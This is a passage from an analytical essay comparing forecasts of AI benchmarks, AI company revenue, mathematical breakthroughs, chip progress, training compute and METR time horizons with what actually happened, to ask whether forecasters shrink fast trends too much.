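| Something Something v2 | Recognising actions in videos | 73.0% | Somewhat higher |
| Adversarial CIFAR-10 | Recognising images altered to fool the system | 70.4% | Somewhat lower |

The results for MATH and MMLU were far into the upper tails of the forecast distributions. The results for the other two benchmarks were less surprising, and the forecasters overestimated progress on one of them, adversarial CIFAR-10, which tests robustness.

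The best system in 2021 scored 6.9 per cent on MATH. In log-odds, the forecasters expected a rise of 0.67, about a quarter of the actual rise of 2.61. But nearly all of the improvement came on the last day of the forecast period, 30 June 2022, when Google announced that its Minerva model had scored 50.3 per cent. Until then the record had been about 7 per cent, so the same forecast would have looked too optimistic a day earlier.

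The forecasters also had no established trend to discount. Developers had tried only a couple of models on MATH, and all of them failed most of the problems. Given that evidence, predicting that the score would nearly double within a year and pass 50 per cent by 2025 was not a cautious forecast. Steinhardt was surprised at the time by how high the 2025 forecast was. So although the MATH forecasts turned out to be far too low, the contest doesn't show whether the forecasters scaled down their estimates of growth.

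Hypermind's software made the forecasters look surer than they were, because it limited how wide a distribution they could enter. Eli Lifland, one of the participants, later estimated that without this limit, a 90 per cent interval for MMLU would have had about a 40 per cent chance of including the result. Lifland thought the MATH result would very probably have been above the 95th percentile even without the limit. Steinhardt had also paid Samotsvety, a group of forecasters with a strong record, for a MATH forecast for 2026 with no such limit. Minerva's 2022 score was already at about the 75th percentile of that forecast.

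In the second year Hypermind's forecasters did well on MATH, better than in the first, but the MMLU result was again far above their range. By June 2023 the MATH record was 69.6 per cent, and OpenAI's GPT-4 had scored 86.4 per cent on MMLU. Steinhardt had also published forecasts in July 2022, and these results fell at the 41st and 66th percentiles of Steinhardt's distributions. The crowd on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, expected slightly more progress than Steinhardt and did slightly better overall. Hypermind's median forecast for MMLU in July 2022 was 72.5 per cent, although Steinhardt calculated that combining two published methods would give 74.2 per cent. That error had little to do with caution about future growth, since the forecast was lower than what known methods could probably achieve.

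### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

Between June and October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute, a non-profit that studies forecasting methods, ran a tournament on threats to humanity. About half of the 169 participants were superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions, mostly on short-run geopolitical questions. The rest were mainly experts on AI, climate change, nuclear weapons or pandemics. According to *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, the participants went through four stages of forecasting and discussion and could earn rewards for persuasive arguments as well as accuracy.

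By mid-2025 the outcomes of 38 of the 172 questions were known, as the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* explains. Four of them were about AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that the two groups had assigned to what happened:

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
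|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

If these are the chances of a result at least as good as the actual one, a calibrated forecaster's figures would average about 50 per cent over many questions. Both groups were well below that. But there were only four questions, and the same improvements in language models raised the scores on all of them. Multiplying the superforecasters' probabilities gives a chance of about 1 in 32,000 that all four results would occur. That would be strong evidence of poor calibration if the outcomes were independent, but they were closer to a single surprise.

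Some superforecasters may also have started from old information. In the first stage, their 95th percentile for MATH in 2024 was 55 per cent, only slightly above Minerva's recent score, and many of them seem not to have known about Minerva. The experts may have done better in that stage simply because they already knew of the result. After discussion, the superforecasters raised their estimates considerably, but the estimates were still too low.

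The same forecasters overestimated progress in climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, whereas the superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50. Machines captured 0.01 million tonnes of carbon dioxide directly from the air that year, whereas the superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million. The experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters in both fields, which made them more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate. Across all resolved questions, the two groups were about equally accurate.

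Air capture fits the pattern of carbon storage and robotaxis, where forecasters expected a take-off from almost nothing and their forecasts were too high. The AI questions fit less well. In 2022 there was no long record of AI results on MATH or at the Olympiad either, but those forecasts were too low. Forecasts can evidently be too high or too low when a technology has no established trend.

Individual participants did worse than two simple algorithms, one that predicted no change and one that continued the current trend. The median of all the participants' forecasts was much better than a typical individual's forecasts. There was weak evidence that it beat the no-change forecast, but it did not beat the trend forecast. These results aren't evidence that forecasters underestimate fast growth. The Institute points out that many of the questions were about rare events that didn't happen or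 quantities that move slowly, and the simple algorithms do well on such questions.

### The AI 2025 survey

For *AI 2025 Forecasts*, Binksmith, Dean and Lifland (2025) surveyed people who follow AI closely. The survey ran from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025 and had 421 respondents after filtering, who competed for a place on a leaderboard. Most had heard of it through the organisers' newsletter or posts on X, and 73 per cent claimed some professional or academic experience in AI. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, helped analyse the results. Half of the respondents expected that by 2030 machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers.

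The last column of the table gives forecast growth as a share of actual growth. Growth is measured in logarithms for revenue, log-odds for percentages, and plain scores for RE-Bench, where a score of 1 matches an expert's reference solution.

| Question, for the end of 2025 | Level when the survey opened | Median forecast | Outcome | Share of growth foreseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 0.94 |
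| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% | 1.44 |
| Cybench (hacking contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 0.52 |
| OSWorld (everyday computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 0.73 |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% | 0.99 |
| Yearly revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7bn | $16bn | $30.4bn | 0.66 |

On the four benchmarks with percentage scores, the median forecasts implied an average rise of 1.98 in log-odds, and the actual average rise was 2.25. Regressing outcomes on forecasts gives a slope of about 0.7. A slope above 1 would have meant the forecasts were compressed, so these results show no sign of compression, but four data points are too few to be conclusive and FrontierMath heavily influences the slope.

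The median of all the FrontierMath forecasts was almost exactly right because two errors happened to cancel. In December, while the survey was open, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had scored about 24 per cent. The median of the forecasts made before the announcement was about 30 percentage points too low, and the median of those made afterwards was about 10 points too high.

Some respondents who overestimated the top score on SWE-bench Verified argued that scores rise quickly once a benchmark reaches the steep part of its S-curve. Others noted that developers were training their models to do well on it. Epoch AI finds these arguments sound and is slightly puzzled that the score stopped near 81 per cent. The main underestimate was on Cybench. Some respondents didn't extrapolate from earlier scores, and many expected companies to avoid publishing results that made their models look dangerous.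 The organisers had also shown them an outdated record of 35 per cent, when another evaluation had already reached 45 per cent.

The respondents also underestimated revenue, which Epoch AI calls the most striking result of the survey. Respondents saw a starting figure of $4.7 billion, and their median forecast was $16 billion. Actual revenue was $30.4 billion. The median respondent predicted logarithmic growth of ln(16/4.7), or 1.23, which is 66% of the actual ln(30.4/4.7), or 1.87. But the starting figure used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024, and Epoch AI puts the correct total for the end of that year at about $6.4 billion. From that figure, predicted growth was 0.92 and actual growth was 1.56, which lowers the share to 59%.

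The correction makes the forecast look worse because $16 billion represents less growth from a higher starting figure. This may be unfair to the respondents. Many said they were extrapolating growth of two or three times a year, so they would probably have forecast more from the higher figure. If the median respondent had 3.4-fold growth in mind, the corrected forecast is $22 billion and the ratio is 0.79.

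Respondents could add an 80 per cent interval to each forecast. On average over seven questions, 77 per cent of the intervals contained the outcome, close to the 80 per cent expected from well-calibrated forecasts, but on the revenue question, only 58 per cent did. On the seventh question, respondents overestimated the growth in public concern. They predicted that the share of Americans calling computers or technology the country's most important problem would rise from about 0.4 per cent to 2 per cent, but it rose to only 0.6 per cent.

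### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a panel (LEAP) that has answered questions about AI nearly every month since June 2025. It began with 339 experts from computer science, economics, industry and policy, alongside superforecasters and members of the public. Experts receive $2,000 for a full year and superforecasters $1,000, with prizes for accuracy and well-argued explanations. The experts spent a median of 44 minutes on each of the first surveys.

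One of the first questions was about FrontierMath, on which the best score at the time was 19 per cent. The median expert predicted 31 per cent by the end of 2025, 55 by the end of 2027 and 75 by the end of 2030. The superforecasters gave similar figures, and the public gave 27, 38 and 50. The best score at the end of 2025 was about 41 per cent. By September 2026 it was 94 per cent, according to *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026).

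The 2025 outcome was within the typical expert's range, just below the 75th percentile of 41.3 per cent, but the later forecasts were much too low. The median expert had put the 75th percentile for the end of 2030 at 93 per cent, and the actual score passed that more than four years early. Panellists with low forecasts had argued that progress was approaching the flat top of its S-curve, that good mathematical training data were scarce, or that language models lacked the necessary creativity. Those with high forecasts cited an older benchmark, MATH, on which scores had risen from 7 to 90 per cent in about three years.

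The panel's forecast for programming was too low. In late 2025 the median expert predicted that the best score on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro would be 14 per cent in 2026 and 33 per cent by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33 per cent soon after the survey closed. Todd gives 53 per cent as the record at the end of 2025.

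These scores are coarse, however, because the hard set had only 15 problems, as a reader of the Institute's report pointed out. When the panel answered, the leading models had each solved one problem, and together they had solved three. GPT-5.2 solved five. What AI could do therefore improved less than the best single score did, and the panel had almost no earlier trend to base a forecast on.

The panel's superforecasters predicted that OpenAI and Anthropic would have combined revenue of $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, but Todd notes that the companies passed $100 billion in July. The companies' own plans were also cautious. Epoch AI cites reports that OpenAI budgeted for 2.2-fold growth in 2026 and that Anthropic projected fourfold growth or less. According to *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026), Anthropic's revenue grew ninefold in 2025, from $1 billion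 to $9 billion, and had reportedly reached $65 billion by the end of July 2026.

In spring 2026 the panel forecast a different measure, the research group METR's time horizon. This is the length of software task, in hours of work for a human expert, that an AI system can complete at a given success rate. At a success rate of 80 per cent, the record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* gives median forecasts for the end of the year of 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for an early version of Anthropic's Mythos model. This already exceeded the public's median forecast for December and was only about 20 minutes below the other two.

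Part of this was due to a delay in measurement, since the panel saw only results METR had published by 20 April. A forecaster who starts from an old record will look too cautious as soon as a new one appears. But the panel also expected growth to slow sharply after 2026. The median expert thought the horizon would reach eight hours by 2030. Going from 3.4 to 8 hours takes one and a quarter doublings, so this implied one doubling about every three years. The superforecasters expected eight hours by 2028, although they usually expect slower progress than experts do.

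The panel's views have become less moderate. In the same survey, panellists again answered an earlier question about how much AI would affect society by 2040 compared with technologies such as electricity. The average answer on a ten-point scale rose by 0.20 among experts and 0.39 among superforecasters in about nine months. A single revision can't show whether the panel updates its forecasts too slowly.

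### Unsolved mathematics

AI researchers did no better at predicting AI's progress in mathematics. AI Impacts surveyed them in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, according to its *FAQ*. In the latest round, in December 2024, more than 1,000 people who had published at leading conferences estimated when AI would solve a major open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize Problem. Todd gives their median answer as about 2054.

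The Millennium Prize Problems are seven mathematical questions for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered prizes in 2000. Mathematicians had solved only one of them by 2025. In August and September of that year, the LEAP panel forecast when AI would solve one or substantially help to solve it. The experts' median probability was 10 per cent by 2027, 20 per cent by 2030 and 60 per cent by 2040, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025). A quarter of the experts put the chance by 2030 at 50 per cent or more, and another quarter put it at 10 per cent or less.

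About a year later, in September 2026, OpenAI published an AI solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which is about the equations of fluid flow. Formal validation could take several years, as Todd notes, but by October AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems. In May of that year, an OpenAI model had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, which is about how many pairs in a set of points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. Understanding AI's *Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them* quotes the mathematician Noga Alon calling the problem "arguably the best known problem" in its field. The share of new mathematics papers that acknowledged using AI rose from 4 per cent in April 2026 to 25 per cent in August, according to Epoch AI's *AI in math*.

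The researchers' median was therefore about 28 years too late. This error doesn't measure shrinkage, because AI had never solved a problem of this kind, so respondents had no growth rate to extend and had to guess where a threshold lay. A median also gives little information about the chance of an early result, since someone whose median was 2054 may still have allowed for a breakthrough before 2030.

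The LEAP figures are complicated instead by the prize rules, which require at least two years between publication and an award. Many panellists with low forecasts argued that this made the 2027 and 2030 dates almost impossible to meet whatever AI achieved, so their low probabilities were partly predictions about the award process. But the rules don't explain why the median expert gave a 40 per cent chance of no solution by 2040.

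### Groups of forecasters compared

Todd, who writes about AI and is a member of the LEAP panel, has compared how well different groups forecast AI progress over the 18 months to October 2026. In Todd's assessment, superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, AI experts underestimated it less, and the leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Todd suggests that when a company leader promised something in six months, expecting it in six to 18 months would have been fairly accurate. Most forecasters, including Todd, were right to expect no large effects on employment or economic growth by 2026.

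This ranking agrees with the 2022 tournament, where experts gave higher probabilities than superforecasters to all four AI outcomes. But 18 months of unusually fast progress will favour whoever expected the most progress, for the same reason that the extremist in the simulation by Lerch and colleagues did best on high outcomes. The same people might not do best in a slow period. Company leaders have an interest in sounding optimistic, and on hydrogen and air capture the more optimistic group was less accurate.

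Any scorecard drawn up before all the deadlines have passed is also biased toward showing underestimates. A forecast for 2030 can be proved too low in 2026, as the FrontierMath forecast was, but it cannot be proved too high until 2030. A list of long-range forecasts already proved wrong will therefore contain only underestimates. Questions whose dates have passed, such as those in the AI 2025 survey, avoid this problem and give more mixed results.

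### Forecasts against the trend of the time

A few of these forecasts had enough earlier data to calculate the trend that forecasters could have extended. FrontierMath scores, for example, rose from about 1 per cent in June 2024 to 19 per cent in April 2025, or 3.7 a year in log-odds. You and Bye estimate that the combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic grew 3.1-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025. For METR's time horizon, the table uses a doubling every four months, the pace of recent models. As before, k is the share of the trend that remains in the forecast, with no growth as the reference rate.

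| Forecast | Trend extrapolation | Median forecast | Outcome | k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld, end of 2025 (AI 2025) | 57% | 60% | 72.6% | 1.1 |
| Revenue, end of 2025 (AI 2025) | $20bn | $16bn | $30.4bn | 0.8 |
| FrontierMath, end of 2025 (LEAP experts) | 77% | 31% | 40.7% | 0.25 |
| FrontierMath, end of 2027 (LEAP experts) | Over 99% | 55% | 94% by September 2026 | 0.16 |
| Revenue, end of 2026 (LEAP superforecasters) | $141bn | $90bn | $105bn by August 2026 | 0.7 |
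| Time horizon, end of 2026 (LEAP superforecasters) | 6.4 hours | 3.5 hours | 3.1 hours by May 2026 | 0.6 |

These figures are rough, because the OSWorld trend rests on two scores from 2024 and the 2026 revenue forecast has a k of 0.7 only if the superforecasters started from the $30 billion figure for the end of 2025. Even so, all four LEAP forecasts are well below the trend, which is evidence of shrinkage. The superforecasters' time-horizon forecast implies a doubling about every seven months, which is METR's long-run rate, so they may have trusted the longer record more than the recent acceleration.

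Shrinkage helped in some of these cases and was a mistake in others. For the end of 2025, the experts' FrontierMath forecast was 10 points too low, but extrapolating the trend would have given a forecast 36 points too high. The experts were right to expect a slowdown in the short run, though they overestimated it somewhat. Over the longer period to September 2026, progress averaged about 3.0 a year in log-odds, much closer to the earlier trend than to the 0.6 a year the experts expected up to the end of 2027.

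The choice of scale matters here too. Extending the FrontierMath scores in a straight line in percentage points, rather than log-odds, gives 34 per cent for the end of 2025, close to the median forecast of 31. One panellist reasoned this way, from jumps of about five points every couple of months, but also expected the jumps to grow. For the end of 2027 the straight line gives 77 per cent, so the panel's forecast of 55 was below the trend on either scale.

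In the AI 2025 survey, by contrast, most of the revenue error came from an acceleration in growth rather than from shrinkage. Measured from the corrected starting figure, the forecast was too low by 0.64 in log terms. About 0.43 of that arose because growth sped up from 3.1-fold to nearly fivefold, and the remaining 0.21 because the forecast was below the trend. If respondents had 3.4-fold growth in mind, they were slightly above the trend, and the whole error came from the acceleration and the outdated starting figure.

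Forecasters sometimes have to predict slower growth than the recent trend. The median LEAP expert predicted that self-driving cars would provide 20 per cent of American ride-hailing trips in 2030, up from 0.27 per cent in late 2024, so their share would roughly double every year. One panellist noted that the market leader, Waymo, had grown about 8.5-fold in the year to March 2025. At that rate, Waymo would provide every ride-hailing trip in the country in less than three years. The median forecast has a k of about 0.4 and may still prove too high.

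The AI 2025 respondents were nearly accurate, which suggests that people who follow a fast-moving field closely can avoid underestimating its growth, at least a year ahead. They might instead have done well because they were unusually optimistic about AI and progress happened to be fast that year. But optimism does not seem to have helped within the group. Respondents who expected machines to surpass human workers by 2030 gave higher benchmark forecasts than the others but scored slightly worse, though the difference was small enough to be chance.

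Both the AI 2025 respondents and the LEAP experts forecast the top FrontierMath score for the end of 2025. The LEAP experts were more senior and answered about half a year later, yet their median was 31 per cent, against the respondents' 40. Much of the difference comes from the starting figures they were shown. The LEAP experts saw Epoch AI's measurement of 19 per cent, while from late December the AI 2025 respondents saw OpenAI's figure of 24. Measured from those figures, the medians imply similar rises in log-odds, 0.65 for the LEAP experts and 0.75 for the respondents, so the respondents were more accurate partly because their starting figure was higher.

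## Predictions of computing power and the trends built on it

Forecasters of AI benchmarks usually had only a year or two of results, while computer chips have improved roughly exponentially for more than sixty years. If a lack of data were the only reason forecasts come out too moderate, forecasts of computing power should not have this problem.

### Moore's law and its expected end

In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded the chipmaker Intel, plotted five points that showed the number of components on the most economical chip doubling every year. He saw no reason for the pace to change for at least ten years, which implied 65,000 components by 1975. Mollick (2006), in a history of Moore's law, judges this forecast quite accurate. The forecast was pure trend extrapolation, with a k of 1. Moore did have some inside knowledge, because the last point represented a chip that his employer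 had not yet released.

In 1975 Moore forecast that the growth rate would halve by 1980, with the doubling time lengthening to about two years. Part of the past growth had come from designers learning to waste less of the chip's surface, and he expected a new kind of memory chip then in development to leave them little more to save. The new memory failed because natural background radiation disturbed it, and the slowdown came almost at once instead of in 1980, so even his reduced forecast was too high.

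Moore's trend line also looks straighter in retrospect than it was. Moore left the chips of 1965 to 1968 off the 1975 graph because none came close to what factories could make, and popular articles then reprinted the graph as a record of all chips. People have since applied the name "Moore's law" to doubling times of 12, 18 and 24 months, and to processor speed as well as component counts. For memory chips from the late 1970s to the mid-1990s, Mollick measured a doubling time of about 26 months. A forecast that Moore's law will continue can therefore mean very different amounts of growth. Over ten years, doubling every 18 months gives about 100-fold growth, while doubling every 26 months gives about 25-fold.

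People have been predicting the end of the trend for nearly as long as it has existed. In the late 1970s the industry expected photolithography, which prints circuits onto silicon with light, to reach its limit by the mid-1980s, but manufacturers kept improving and using it. IRDS (2023), the industry roadmap's own history, describes fears that chips would leak too much current after 2000. Chip History reprints a passage from the mid-1990s, when people were already asking "once more" whether progress was near its end. The Chip Letter's *Moore on Moore* quotes Intel's Mark Bohr joking that the end was "always 10 years away".

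This record of failed forecasts is weak evidence about the next one, because a trend can end only once and every premature forecast of its end counts as a failure while it lasts. Some of the limits were also real. Until the 2000s, smaller transistors used proportionally less power, which let designers run them faster without overheating the chip. That stopped, and chip designers report that overall progress has been slower than Moore's pace since about 2010, according to the Wikipedia article *Moore's law*. Two years into that slowdown, an Intel vice president saw "no end in sight" to the industry's ability to find new techniques, in Scientific American's *Moore's Law*. A more recent forecast, Epoch AI's *Predicting GPU Performance*, assumes that transistors cannot shrink below roughly the size of a silicon atom and predicts that today's type of graphics chip will stop improving between 2027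 and 2035.

### The chip industry's roadmap

Chip companies also published an official roadmap, and its 2000 edition is a clear case of shrinkage toward an older, slower pace. The roadmap divided progress into generations, each of which reduced the smallest features to about 0.7 times their previous size and so fitted twice as many into the same area. A generation had previously taken three years. According to *Overall Roadmap Technology Characteristics*, the committee had noticed by 1999 that the pace might be moving to two years, yet it kept the three-year gap to the next generation. A year later it accepted that this generation would arrive in 2001, after only two years. But all three of its scenarios for the years after 2001 returned to a three-year pace, including the one labelled "most aggressive".

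The recent trend was therefore 0.35 a year in logarithms and the reference rate 0.23, a gap that compounds to a factor of four over twelve years. The most aggressive scenario had a k of zero and implied 45-nanometre features in 2010. Intel was selling what it called 45-nanometre processors by the end of 2007, although the roadmap measured memory chips, so its scale does not match Intel's exactly. *Looking to the Future* compares an early edition of the roadmap with the industry of 2016 and finds errors in both directions. The edition predicted that features would shrink more slowly than they did, but it also predicted silicon wafers of up to 400 millimetres, and factories were still using 300.

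The roadmap was far too optimistic about clock speed, the number of cycles that a processor completes each second. The 2005 edition predicted that it would rise by about 17 per cent a year until 2022. The 2007 edition, which started from 4.7 gigahertz, cut this to about 8 per cent because chips were using too much power. That still implied about 15 gigahertz in 2022, when the fastest desktop processors on sale ran at a little under 6. Moore's forecast of 1975 had also halved the growth rate and was still too high.

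These numbers were partly targets. Companies planned their production around the expected pace, which Mollick argues made Moore's law to some extent self-fulfilling. The roadmap is weaker evidence about forecasters than its length suggests, because the people who set the dates could also work to meet them.

### Back-testing the trend

A fairer test would extend the trend for many technologies, whether or not anyone had made a famous prediction about them. *How predictable is technological progress?* does this with a simple model in which the logarithm of a technology's cost, y, follows a random walk with drift:

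y(t) = y(t − 1) + μ + n(t)

Here μ is the average yearly change, which is negative when the technology gets cheaper, and n(t) is a random shock with standard deviation K. Shocks are permanent, so after a bad year costs keep falling from the new, higher level instead of returning to the old trend line.

To forecast τ years ahead, the method takes the average change over the past m years, multiplies it by τ and adds the result to today's value. The forecast can go wrong for two reasons. The average misses the true drift by an error with variance K²/m, and looking τ years ahead multiplies that error by τ. New shocks also accumulate, adding K² to the variance every year. Together they give

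variance of the forecast error = K²(τ + τ²/m)

With five years of data and a ten-year horizon, the variance of the forecast error is proportional to 10 + 20, where the 20 comes from misjudging the slope. That is two-thirds of the variance. With sixteen years of data, the total falls from 30 to about 16.

Farmer and Lafond began with 66 technologies, ranging from transistors to beer, and kept the 53 whose costs had fallen by a statistically significant amount. For each possible year, they extended the trend of the previous five years and compared it with what followed. This produced 6,391 forecasts up to 20 years ahead. They divided each error by the technology's K so they could pool the results. The errors grew with the horizon much as the formula implies, but the average squared error was about twice as large, because good years tend to follow good years. The model fit once they allowed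 for that correlation.

The forecasts showed no significant bias in either direction up to 11 years ahead. Beyond that, costs fell slightly more slowly than the trend implied, though few of the records are long enough to test this. Someone who routinely assumed that costs would fall at half the trend rate would therefore have been too pessimistic on average in forecasts up to about a decade ahead.

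The sample favours this result somewhat. The test for excluding a technology used its whole record, including the years to be forecast, so it removed some trends that had stopped or reversed. One of the 13 excluded technologies was nuclear power, whose costs rose. Human judgment was no more reliable there, since experts underestimated American nuclear costs by a factor of about three for several decades. The average error could also be near zero even if the fastest trends slowed down and the slowest sped up, in which case shrinking the forecasts somewhat towards the average trend would have helped.

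The model does not shrink its median forecast, but its intervals are wide, especially for fast-improving technologies, which also had the largest shocks. In 33 years of data on solar panels, the logarithm of the price fell by an average of 0.10 a year, and K was 0.15. The median forecast made in 2013 was that panels would cost less than a fifth as much in 2030. After allowing for correlated shocks, the standard deviation of the forecast was about 1.03 in logarithms, which left a 5 per cent chance that panels would cost more in 2030 than in 2013.

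Many analysts prefer to forecast costs from production, using an experience curve, also known as Wright's law, in which cost falls by the same percentage each time cumulative production doubles. Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017), in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, ran the same kind of test on 51 technologies. For the experience curve they used the actual later production figures, which no forecaster would have had, and its forecasts were still only slightly better than those from the plain time trend.

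Production tends to grow exponentially, and cumulative production grows even more smoothly because one unusual year changes it little. Suppose the logarithm of cumulative production grows at a steady rate q, and the logarithm of cost changes by ω for each unit of that growth. The logarithm of cost then changes at the steady rate ωq. For solar panels, ω was −0.38 and q was 0.32, so ωq was −0.12, the same as the trend measured directly from prices.

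An overly moderate forecast of one trend can therefore make the forecast of another too moderate. A modeller who uses an experience curve and expects cumulative production to grow at half its recent logarithmic rate will also expect costs to fall at half their recent rate. The flat solar projections would have led to forecasts of costs falling too slowly. Lafond and colleagues caution, however, that the correlation between production and cost does not establish that producing more makes a technology cheaper.

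### Computing power for training AI

In its 2018 post *AI and Compute*, OpenAI estimated that the computing power used in the largest AI training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, or grown about 11.5-fold a year. Growth has since been slower. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) gives fivefold growth a year since 2020 for leading language models, or a doubling every 5.2 months, with total growth of about 10,000-fold. Had the earlier rate continued for the same length of time, the total would have been about 1.2 million-fold, 120 times the actual figure. The best k, with a reference rate of zero, would have been about 0.66.

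Money was the obvious constraint, because chips improve much more slowly than training runs grow. Since 2023 the performance that a dollar buys has risen by 49 per cent a year, so 11.5-fold yearly growth in computing power would require spending to rise almost eightfold each year. The cost of a training run would then rise from $5 million to $140 billion within five years. At the 3.5-fold yearly growth in cost that Epoch AI reports, it would reach about $2.6 billion.

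Even the slower trend depends partly on growth that cannot last. Training runs have become about 1.4 times longer each year, and Epoch AI calculates that runs of more than about nine months make little economic sense. The leading developers would reach that limit around 2027. If nothing replaced this source of growth, the yearly increase in training compute would fall from fivefold to about 3.6-fold. Growth in the computing power of newly sold AI chips has already slowed, from roughly sixfold in 2023 to 2.5-fold a year since 2024.

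Ajeya Cotra's *Forecasting TAI with Biological Anchors* (2020), a draft report for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, used assumptions about computing power to estimate when AI might transform the economy. Cotra assumed that the most expensive training run would cost about $1 billion in 2025, that this spending would then double every two years, and that the price of computing would halve every two and a half years.

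Cotra's figure for 2025 was about right. Training xAI's Grok 4, released that year, took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations, according to Epoch AI. That comes to about $700 million if an H100 chip costs $2 an hour and runs at 40 per cent of its peak speed. The largest training runs cost a few million dollars in 2020, and Cotra correctly expected very fast growth from there.

The assumptions for later years are much more moderate. They have spending double every two years, which is 41 per cent growth a year, and falling prices add 32 per cent more computing per dollar each year. Together these give 1.9-fold growth a year, compared with the fivefold trend, so k is about 0.4. This may prove too low, but continuing the trend from a $700 million run in 2025 would require one costing more than $350 billion in 2030. Grok 4 was still the largest known run in mid-2026, although companies now disclose so little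 that a larger one could have gone unnoticed.

### The Metaculus AI Progress tournament

Open Philanthropy (2023) analysed forecasts it had commissioned from Metaculus in 2019, with prizes for accuracy. Of the 111 questions, 69 had clear outcomes by June 2023. For each of these, Open Philanthropy calculated the share of the crowd's forecast distribution below the actual result. If forecasts are unbiased, these shares should be spread evenly between 0 and 1, and they were when all the questions were taken together.

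The forecasts looked balanced overall because errors in opposite directions offset each other. Forecasters underestimated progress on benchmarks but overestimated growth in computing power and in the number of new research papers. They may also have slightly overestimated economic measures such as technology companies' share prices, though that difference could be due to chance. Forecasts that were too optimistic usually missed by a wide margin, with the result more likely to fall below the 10th percentile than between the 10th and the 50th.

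The computing questions covered the performance of graphics chips for their price and the combined power of the world's 500 fastest supercomputers, which a public list has tracked since 1993. Few measures of technology have a longer record, yet the crowd's forecast for this one was too high. It is doubtful that this result applies to AI, because most of those supercomputers run scientific simulations and some of the fastest have no graphics chips. But it is evidence against the idea that forecasters underestimate every exponential trend.

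The crowd was not very accurate. Its average score was 0.70, against 2.17 for all questions of this type on the site, and about 30 per cent of its forecasts scored worse than treating every value in the permitted range as equally likely. An earlier Metaculus series on AI, with 34 resolved questions, showed no bias either. Its 23 yes-or-no questions had a calibration slope of about 2, which suggests that the probabilities were too moderate, but the uncertainty range included a slope of 1.

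### METR's time horizon

METR's time horizon has a much shorter record than Moore's law, but its points also lie close to a straight line on a logarithmic axis. To measure it, METR times human experts on a set of software tasks, gives the same tasks to AI agents, and fits a curve for each agent that relates its chance of success to the logarithm of the human time.

In March 2025, METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* reported that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Models released from 2024 onwards suggested a doubling time nearer four months. The best model at the time, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had an 80 per cent horizon of about 15 minutes. Over the next fourteen months, doubling every seven months would have raised this to one hour, and doubling every four months to 2.8 hours. METR's May 2026 figure for an early version of Mythos was 3.1 hours.

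The recent rate was therefore a better guide than the long-run rate implied by the LEAP superforecasters' median. That was harder to see in 2025, because the faster recent rate was estimated from only a handful of models, while the long-run rate was based on six years of models. METR's measurements also become less certain as the time horizon grows, because it has few tasks that take an expert many hours.

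### AI 2027

*AI 2027*, a scenario that the non-profit AI Futures Project published in April 2025, assumed more than a continuation of these trends. In it, AI speeds up AI research more and more, which amounts to a k above 1. During 2027, machines take over all coding and then surpass humans in general ability.

Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, checked their own scenario after its first year. For each quantity they estimated how fast it had moved compared with the scenario, and they put the overall pace at about 65 per cent. In July 2026, with more data, they raised this to about 75 per cent. Some of the individual results were:

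| Measure | *AI 2027* | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| OpenAI valued at $500bn | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| OpenAI's annualised revenue | $18bn | about $20bn |

The scenario's largest miss among these was on software repairs, where the score started at 72 per cent and rose by only about a fifth as much as predicted. Revenue was the exception. *AI 2027* underestimated it, but by only about 10 per cent, far less than the AI 2025 survey's respondents had. Computing power grew mostly on schedule, except possibly for the largest single training run. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo doubted that any company had done a training run substantially larger than the one for OpenAI's GPT-4.5, released a year earlier.

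The grade for METR's time horizon depends on which curve counts as the prediction. Progress was 66 per cent as fast as the graph published with the scenario showed, but that graph contained an error. Compared with the curve the forecasters had meant to plot, which came from a central run of the model, progress was 104 per cent as fast. The estimate of how much AI speeds up research is also behind the prediction, mainly because the forecasters now think the effect was smaller to begin with.

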